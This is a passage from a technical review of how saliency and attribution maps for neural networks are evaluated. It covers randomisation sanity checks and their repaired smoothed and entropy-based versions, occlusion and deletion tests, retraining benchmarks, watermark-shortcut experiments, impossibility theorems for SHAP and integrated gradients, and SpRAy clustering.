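The critique works better as a defence of composite LRP, which Binder's group used in the VGG-16 demonstration. Composite LRP's maps do change with the class being explained.

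Other researchers now run the two tests together. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, says the map should change both when the network's parameters change and when the user asks about another class. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite images, compares the maps of two classes using SSIM. The noise theorem also applies to this comparison, so a random map would look perfectly class-sensitive.

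### Is occlusion a fair judge?

Binder and colleagues base their argument on the disagreement between the occlusion and randomisation tests, so it would be weaker if occlusion were the unreliable one. They concede that occlusion creates implausible images and that the result depends on how the experimenter alters a region. They prefer it because it evaluates the trained network that people use, while nobody would deploy a network with random upper layers. But the random network in the randomisation test is a control, like a placebo in a drug trial, so it does not need to be useful in itself.

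*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires that the scores predict the effects of an intervention and that the intervention be valid. It considers masking valid only if the model saw masked inputs during training. By that standard, blurring patches of a photograph is questionable for a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, although a blurred patch is less unusual than a black square. Tests that alter the input can also disagree with each other. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) cites work by Nielsen and colleagues in which methods that did well at deletion, which removes features, did poorly at insertion, which adds them back.

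Occlusion also cannot detect that a method is insensitive to the class if the experimenter tests only one class per image. Suppose a photograph shows a single dog and a method highlights the dog for every class. Blurring the highlighted regions will quickly lower the score for "dog". The same map would explain the score for "cat" poorly, but the experimenter never tests that class. LRP and Guided Backpropagation can therefore be good at finding the regions that matter and still be insensitive to the top layers.

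*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) supports this reading. It describes such tests by the inputs they compare, how they assess each comparison and how they combine the results, and considers what justifies each choice in a particular setting. Its framework covers only tests of a fixed model, so it includes occlusion but not weight randomisation, which changes the model.

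A 2026 test of a medical image transformer found the same gap. In *qZACH-ViT*, RISE and a version of attention rollout scored well when the experimenters altered the input, but their maps before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity near 1. Their pixel rankings had deteriorated, so the similarity was partly an artefact, but the paper still advises caution about their strong results.

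### Smoothed and complexity-based versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two repaired versions of the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their group overlaps with Binder's.

The smoothed version removes noise from the maps before comparing them. For both the original and the randomised network, the experimenter adds random noise to the input 50 times, computes a map each time and averages the maps. The experimenter then measures the similarity between the two averages.

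The complexity-based version doesn't compare the maps with each other at all. It sorts the scores of each map into 100 bins and computes the entropy

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$ and $B$ is the number of bins. The result of the test is the relative increase after all the weights have been randomised:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

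where $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ the new one. If the scores fill two bins equally before randomisation and four bins equally afterwards, the entropy doubles from $\log 2$ to $\log 4$, so $q = 1$. *REPEAT* (2024), which used this version to test uncertainty estimates, explains the reasoning: a trained network's explanation should be focused and have low entropy, while a random network's should be mostly random and have high entropy.

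The definitions imply different results for some simple cases:

| Maps before and after randomisation | Original test | Smoothed version | Complexity-based version |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random noise each time | Passes | Passes | No effect |
| The same outline | Fails | Fails | No effect |
| The same outline plus new noise each time | Can pass | Fails | Almost no effect |
| The same scores moved to other pixels | Passes | Passes | No effect |

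The smoothed version detects a fixed pattern hidden by noise, but not a map that is only noise, because two averages of unrelated noise are still unrelated. The complexity-based version detects both, but entropy ignores where the scores are. As the last row shows, it therefore treats a map that moves from a dog to a cat as unchanged if the distribution of scores stays the same.

#### What changed in the rankings

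Hedström and colleagues tested ten attribution methods, with random maps as a control, on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and two small networks. In the smoothed version of the test, the SSIM rose strongly for gradient-based methods but barely changed for the z+ rule and Guided Backpropagation. This confirms that noise had been helping gradient-based methods in the original test. But the largest difference between two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Removing the noise therefore closed only about a tenth of the gap, and something else must explain the rest.

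Smoothing also changes the method being tested, since a plain gradient averaged over noisy inputs is SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge this and add that noisiness is arguably a real property of a method that an evaluation should not remove.

The complexity-based version changed the rankings more. Guided Backpropagation rose above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original result. Random maps consistently ranked lower than in the original test, as they should, but they did not always rank last. In some settings, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below them. No method was best on every network and dataset.

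Hedström and colleagues also compared the consistency of the three versions' results. A reliable test should give similar results after a slight change to the input or network and different ones after a disruptive change. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 in 16 comparisons. The complexity-based version scored highest in nine of them and the smoothed version in the other seven, with top scores between 0.55 and 0.74. The repaired tests were therefore more reliable than the original on average, but many of the differences were small and even the best scores were well below 1.

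#### Starting from the bottom

Another way to repair the test is to randomise the layers nearest the input first, which destroys the strong activations that would otherwise persist. In Hedström and colleagues' experiment, all the methods changed more in this order, including the z+ rule and Guided Backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected in the original order. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly. In both orders, accuracy on ImageNet fell to about 0.1%, which is chance level, after the first layer was randomised.

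Every method tested responded at least somewhat to randomisation, so they all pass the yes-or-no check. But passing when layers are randomised from the bottom up does not show that an attribution map depends on the top layers. Randomising the first layer already changes everything the upper layers receive, and the map can change for that reason alone. Randomising from the top down is still more informative about how the network turned its features into a class.

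### Controls and broader criteria

Recent studies keep the randomisation test but differ in how they guard against its faults. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, lists it as a test of fidelity, with versions that randomise all the weights at once or layer by layer from either end. *Hidden Monotonicity* cites the critique by Binder's group and presents its own randomisation results only as a complementary diagnostic. *Playing the network backward* omits SSIM because of the same critique and uses HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values instead. This removes one measure that rewards noise but keeps another, and taking absolute values discards the signs that Sundararajan and Taly had shown to be important.

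*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, deals with the missing threshold by adding controls. It randomises the model with five different seeds and makes four comparisons:

1. The trained model's map with a random model's map.
2. The trained model's map with the input.
3. The maps of two random models with each other.
4. A random model's map with the input.

The third comparison shows how similar two maps can be when neither model has learned anything, as the value of 0.424 did for the digits. The second and fourth show how much of each map copies the input. *GNN-VIEW* applies a significance test to the differences, using 50 randomly chosen predictions and the 50 with the largest errors. This gives the yes-or-no check a justified threshold without turning it into a ranking, but it does not solve the noise problem, because random maps would be equally dissimilar in every comparison.

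In *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) aim to replace separate tests with one criterion, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness, which measures how well explanations align with the model they explain. They apply it to language, images and tabular data.

A broader criterion still requires the experimenter to choose settings. *The Price of Freedom* treats this choice as something an attacker could exploit, and finds that small changes to an evaluation's settings can change its results substantially. The repaired randomisation tests also have settings, such as the number of bins and the amount of noise, so a researcher could favour a method by trying several values and reporting the ones that give it the best result.

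## Do methods that pass these tests find the features that matter?

Passing the constant-shift and randomisation tests is a poor guide to how useful an attribution map will be. Plain gradients pass both tests, but on several benchmarks they are among the worst methods at locating the object a network recognised. Some LRP rules that do badly on the randomisation test locate objects well and do well on deletion tests.

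The other benchmarks also have faults, and two results count against a wide range of methods. In a 2026 experiment, attribution maps highlighted a watermark about as much whether or not it carried information about the class. A theorem shows that integrated gradients and SHAP cannot reliably answer some simple questions about how a model behaves near an input.

### Deleting features and retraining the network

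When the output changes in a deletion test, the network may have lost evidence, or it may be reacting to an input unlike anything in its training data. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, and a model computes

$$f(x) = x_1 + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The second term is zero for every real input, so the output at $(2, 2)$ is 2. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 2, but setting $x_2$ to zero raises it by 10. The test measures a large effect for $x_2$, although the term that contains it contributes nothing to predictions on real data.

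The fill value also acts as a baseline, which favours maps whose own baseline resembles it.

Many researchers remove features in both orders and measure the area between the two curves. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did this in their study of single cells, citing the reduced influence of unnatural inputs. But that influence cancels out only if both orders produce equally unnatural inputs. Removing the most relevant pixels first may leave a hole where the object was, while removing the least relevant first may leave the object on a blank background.

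Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with unnatural inputs by retraining the network:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

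The new network has seen the filled areas during training, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried information about the class. On three sets of photographs, removing the pixels chosen by gradients, integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation lowered accuracy no more than removing pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not improve the selection either, but averaging the squares of the noisy gradients did much better than random. Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP.

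Retraining replaces one problem with another, because the new network can use evidence that the old one ignored. In the example with two equal features, a correct map credits $x_1$. If the experimenter removes $x_1$, a retrained network can use $x_2$ instead and lose no accuracy, so the correct map scores poorly. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the answer, as when a blank patch has the outline of a 7. The retraining test therefore measures how much unique information the highlighted pixels held, and only indirectly what the original network used.

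### Image grids with known locations

An experimenter can avoid deleting anything by building a task in which some parts of the input cannot affect the output. In 2022, Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, did this with grids of 2 × 2 photographs. They used two ImageNet networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, and only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. For each method and type of grid, they computed 2,000 maps and measured the share of positive relevance in the correct cell:

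$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p} A^+(p)},$$

where $A^+(p)$ is the positive part of pixel $p$'s score. A perfect map scores 1, and a map that spreads relevance evenly scores 0.25.

In the ordinary version of the test, the network processes the whole grid, so a dog in one corner may raise the score for another breed in the opposite corner. Relevance in the "wrong" cell can therefore be correct. To prevent this, Rao and colleagues built a second version in which each photograph has its own classification output, with no connections to the other three photographs. They also put the same class in two opposite corners to detect methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

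Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test but failed this one. It highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could affect the output. Highlighting the other is a definite error, whereas a low score on the ordinary grid may not be. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions before weighting the feature maps, so it highlights the same features wherever they occur.

Gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients were nearly perfect on the disconnected grid, but this was almost guaranteed because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. On the ordinary grid, their positive scores at the input layer were almost as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it.

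Grad-CAM usually locates objects better than other methods, partly because it explains only the last layers of the network, which is an easier problem. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients and gradient × input to the same late layer, both located the correct cell about as well as Grad-CAM did.

Blurring the finished maps also helped. With a blur of 257 pixels on images 448 pixels wide, integrated gradients at the input layer of VGG11 did better than Grad-CAM at the final layer. The speckled maps contained the right information, but only as an average over large areas.

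Blurring helped gradient × input on VGG11, but not on ResNet18 or on a VGG11 with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation scrambles the signs of the contributions by centring the activations around zero. This resembles the input-shift problem, except that the shift occurs inside the network.

They did not test LRP, but the 2023 extension of their benchmark included its z+ rule, which ignores negative contributions. The rule failed badly when an extra layer exploited this. On CLEVR-XAI, where the network had simply learned to find one object among several, the same rule did best.

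### Locating the object or lowering the output

A 2026 comparison shows that the choice of measure can change which method scores best on the same images. *Playing the network backward* describes the backward pass as a two-player game and uses this description to derive new variants of the αβ rule. A temperature setting controls how strongly relevance concentrates on the largest contributions.

The comparison used the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and 565 ImageNet photographs with exact outlines of the objects. Methods with adjustable settings were first tuned on 50 other images to locate objects well. The deletion score is the area under the curve for the first 20% of removals, and lower is better. The last column gives the largest change in the map after a slight change to the input, and lower is again better.

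| Method | Relevance inside the object | Highest score is on the object | Deletion score | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 0.706 | 7.02 | 0.597 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.961 | 7.50 | 0.897 |
| γ rule | 0.644 | 0.873 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.855 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| αβ rule, untuned | 0.509 | 0.724 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
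| αβ rule, tuned game variant | 0.711 | 0.825 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

The tuned variant put the most relevance inside the object, but AttnLRP and the γ rule did clearly better on the deletion test. Much of this disagreement arises because concentrating relevance inside the object's outline improves localisation even if the network also relied on the surroundings, whereas a method can do well on the deletion test by finding evidence anywhere in the picture. Near the tuned settings, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 spread relevance into the background and lowered localisation from 0.723 to 0.461.

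Tuning explains only part of the gap. Choosing the settings for deletion instead improved the game variant's score to 6.78, which was still worse than AttnLRP's 6.43.

KernelSHAP's 0.961 is partly due to how the test counts hits. KernelSHAP gives every pixel in a patch the same score, and the test counts a hit if any pixel of the top patch is inside the object. When the test instead used a single random pixel from that patch, KernelSHAP scored lower than a version of the game variant that averages over transformed images.

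The plain gradient was worst in all four columns, behind even the untuned αβ rule, whose map had kept more of its structure after full randomisation than any other. Noise is a likely reason, as it was for the similar reversal that Binder and colleagues found between occlusion and randomisation.

The reversal does not refute the criticism that the αβ rule ignores later layers, because these measures, like the occlusion test, cover only one class per photograph.

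*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* offers a theoretical reason for the low sensitivity. It proves limits on the size of the αβ rule's scores that do not depend on the size of the network's weights. But these limits do not determine which pixels receive the scores, so they can explain only part of why the pattern persists.

### Checking explanations against biology

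In the single-cell study, LRP had the highest deletion scores on all three networks. On scGPT, LRP scored about 5 and Attention Rollout scored 0.885. Attention Rollout scored close to zero on both versions of Cell2Sentence. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then compared the LRP scores with two kinds of biological evidence.

The first comparison used marker genes, which biologists already associate with particular cell types. The data were about 61,000 blood cells and 61,000 brain-cell nuclei. LRP ranked the marker genes much higher than chance or ranking genes by activity would. For closely related types of blood cell, the markers also ranked higher when the network's prediction was correct.

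This evidence supports LRP without relying on deletion. But the marker lists are incomplete, so a network may correctly use a gene that no list contains. A poor match could also come from the network rather than the method.

For the second comparison, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simulated 128 genes, each regulated by ten others, so each gene's true regulators were known exactly. They trained a network to predict what happens when one gene's activity is artificially raised or lowered. LRP traced the predictions back to the activity of the genes in an unaltered cell and to a separate input that specifies which gene is altered.

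The relevance of the altered gene's activity recovered the true connections only modestly, though better than chance ($p = 0.001$), and did not show whether a gene raised or lowered its targets. Masking the gene's activity and measuring the effect on the output gave similarly weak results. This suggests the network had not learned to use that input in a way that reflected the regulation, so the mismatch is not good evidence against LRP.

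The result was much better for the input that identifies the altered gene. Removing this input lowered the correlation between predicted and true changes from 0.506 to 0.035, so the network depended on it heavily. LRP's scores for it had an absolute rank correlation of 0.814 with the changes that its removal caused. LRP agreed less well with leave-one-out scores in BERT, probably in part because different words in a film review can carry the same information, whereas no other input to this network identifies the altered gene.

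The study also shows how a weak control can make a map look better than it is. In a test limited to the six genes that changed most, the LRP scores recovered known connections better than two ordinary random controls, but no better than random regulatory networks in which every gene kept its number of connections. The scores picked out genes that respond strongly but did not separate direct targets from indirect ones.

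### Does a highlighted watermark reveal a shortcut?

LRP famously highlighted the copyright tag on the horse pictures. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether a map would highlight such a mark even if it was unrelated to the class.

The experiment used three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures, made by adding a translucent watermark to some of the pictures. The table gives each network's chance of scoring a random dog picture above a random cat picture, for three kinds of test data.

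| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative: 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative: 50% of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first network's performance fell sharply when the watermark stopped predicting the class, which shows that it had used the watermark as a shortcut. A useful map should therefore highlight the watermark much more for this network than for the second.

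To measure this, Clark and colleagues divided the average absolute score in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was about 1 for pictures without a watermark and about 2 for the same pictures with one, whichever data the network had trained on. The next table shows how much of the variation in this ratio is explained by whether the test picture has a watermark and by whether the watermark was informative in training.

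| Method | Watermark in the test picture | Informative or uninformative in training |
|---|---|---|
| DeconvNet | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% |
| αβ rule | 54% | 3% |
| Edge detector, no network | 39% | 0% |

All five methods gave the watermark slightly more relevance when it had been informative, but the difference was too small to be useful for a single picture. The maps highlighted the watermark most for networks trained without watermarks. They also failed to reflect the watermark's absence, which is as informative as its presence when the watermark always appears in the same place. The ratio for pictures without one stayed near 1.

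#### What the maps may have got right

A feature can influence a network without carrying information about the class. The networks trained without watermarks did worse when watermarks appeared, so the watermarks affected their outputs, and a map that highlights them may be correct. A network trained with uninformative watermarks may also need to detect the watermark to subtract it from the image. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that maps do not identify informative features than that they misdescribe the network.

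The measure also discards the sign of the scores. A network that has learned to associate the watermark with dogs should treat it as evidence for "dog" and against "cat", but absolute values hide this difference. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) shows signed LRP maps for a network that had learned to associate a bold watermark with smiling. The watermark counted in favour of "smiling" and, in one picture, against "not smiling". These are only a few selected pictures, but they suggest that signed maps may contain information that the ratio misses.

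Clark and colleagues' conclusion still applies to anyone who treats a bright watermark in a heatmap as proof that the model uses a shortcut. Confirming the shortcut requires a further test, such as removing the watermark and checking whether the prediction changes.

#### Inverting the colours

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 0 meant bright and 1 meant dark, to find out what the methods were responding to. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well as before. But adding the watermark now lowered the relevance that LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP assigned to its area, instead of raising it. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for the networks trained on watermarked images.

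This is the same input-invariance failure, but in networks trained separately on each encoding. LRP-ε is close to gradient × input, so its scores tend to be larger where the pixel values are larger. The αβ rule and DeconvNet still highlighted the watermark after the inversion, which suggests that they respond more to its edges.

A second study changed the brightness of whole pictures, using 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In one version of the training data, half of the animal pictures were darker and half of the vehicle pictures were brighter. Networks trained on this version relied heavily on brightness, and their performance fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the class. For four of the five methods, the share of relevance given to brightness depended mainly on how bright the test picture was, regardless of what the network had learned.

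DeconvNet was the exception, because its scores for brightness differed between normal and altered pictures only for the networks that had learned to use brightness. Yet it is one of the methods whose maps barely change when the top layers are randomised.

### Questions that complete methods cannot answer

People often use attribution scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that methods that are both complete and linear are no more reliable than guessing for many such predictions. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

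Three models with a single feature are enough to show the problem. The input is 2 and the baseline is 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Effect of a small increase at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | Output rises |
| $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | No change |
| $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | Output falls |

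Under completeness, the score must be 2 in every row, because only one feature can account for the difference from the baseline. We therefore cannot tell from the score whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output. Other models get a score of zero even though their output is rising or falling at the input. Because of linearity, adding more features in separate terms does not remove the ambiguity.

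The theorem describes a user who sees only the scores and must decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near the input. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models that fit the first description, and the sensitivity the same for the second. For any decision rule,

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit.

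Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three practical questions. A user may ask whether the output responds to small changes in a feature. A loan applicant may ask whether to raise or lower some value to improve the chance of approval, a problem called recourse. A doctor may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the predicted probability of disease, which people try to answer by checking whether the attribution method highlights the watermark.

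#### What escapes the theorem

The proof requires a class of models whose slope can change freely away from the input, as it can in ReLU networks, and a baseline outside the range of changes the user is asking about. It does not apply if the model is known to be linear, because the behaviour at the baseline then determines the slope everywhere.

The plain gradient is neither complete nor dependent on a baseline, and it correctly describes how the model's output responds to sufficiently small changes in a feature. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with different values of the feature, which measures the effect directly without an attribution method.

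The theorem does not cover most LRP rules, since it assumes that scores depend only on the function, not on the network's wiring. But conservation creates the same difficulty. A rule that passes all the relevance to the input also gives each model in the table a score of 2.

A method can fail on these questions and still do well on a deletion test. In all three models, replacing the feature with 0 lowers the output by 2, which matches the score. The deletion test measures the effect of a large change, from the feature's original value to the fill value, while the theorem concerns the model's behaviour close to the input.

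A worst-case result might matter little if the models that produce it were rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random. Under mild conditions on the baseline, the score and the slope had different signs for between 25% and 50% of the curves.

They then tested trained networks on eight standard datasets, with ten networks per dataset and 20 test examples. They found the true answer for each feature by varying that feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing on both recourse and spurious features. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, did better on simple tabular data. All the methods performed about as well as guessing on images, but the image test treated each pixel as a separate feature. Single pixels rarely have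 much effect, so the test is weaker evidence about whether a map can identify an important region.

### Can maps reveal a fault nobody suspects?

Attribution maps may be most useful when they reveal a fault that nobody thought to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on images with added artefacts, confirmed that the networks relied on them, and tested whether explanations would reveal this to a user who did not know what the artefact was. The methods they evaluated were ineffective, especially for artefacts that do not appear as a distinct object, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes pointed to an artefact that the network did not use, which fits the later watermark results.

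Looking at many maps together might work better than judging them one by one. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) clusters similar maps, so pictures classified by a shortcut should end up apart from the rest. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy with concept relevance propagation, an extension of LRP, on networks that had learned known shortcuts.

In most of their datasets, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of pictures from at least one class, leaving groups of only ten exceptions among 1,000 pictures. The table shows how many of the pictures SpRAy assigned to the smallest groups belonged there.

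| Task | Shortcut | Correct assignments in the smallest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 100% and 82% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 20% and 58% |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 76% and 63% |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Colour differences between hospitals | 82% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | No usable clusters |

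The first two rows are for data with two groups of ten exceptions, and the cancer row is for data with one group. SpRAy worked well only for the simplest shortcut. In the worst case, only six of the 30 pictures it assigned to a group belonged there. The network in that test did have a shortcut to find, since it relied heavily on the watermark and classified only 7.3% of its weakest group correctly.

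These results probably overstate what an unsuspecting user could achieve. Delzer and Bender knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they drew the clusters by hand after trying many settings because automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups. Maps that looked sensible did not always produce good clusters, and some that looked worse produced better ones.

In some of the unexpected clusters, SpRAy may have found real shortcuts that nobody had planted. For the hair-colour task, the maps grouped the pictures by background colour instead of gender, and background colour may have been correlated with the label. In one version of the cancer data, they grouped pictures with a black bar across them, and the bar appeared in only one class.

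Poor clusters also limit attempts to repair the network. On the smiling task, a correction method that penalises sensitivity to the shortcut raised average accuracy across the groups from 51.3% to 68.7% with the true labels, but only to 57.0% with labels from SpRAy. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which needs no such labels, reached 79.6%. It generates altered pictures that change the network's decision, and a teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. The teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, so the experiments did not test how well a person would do in that role.
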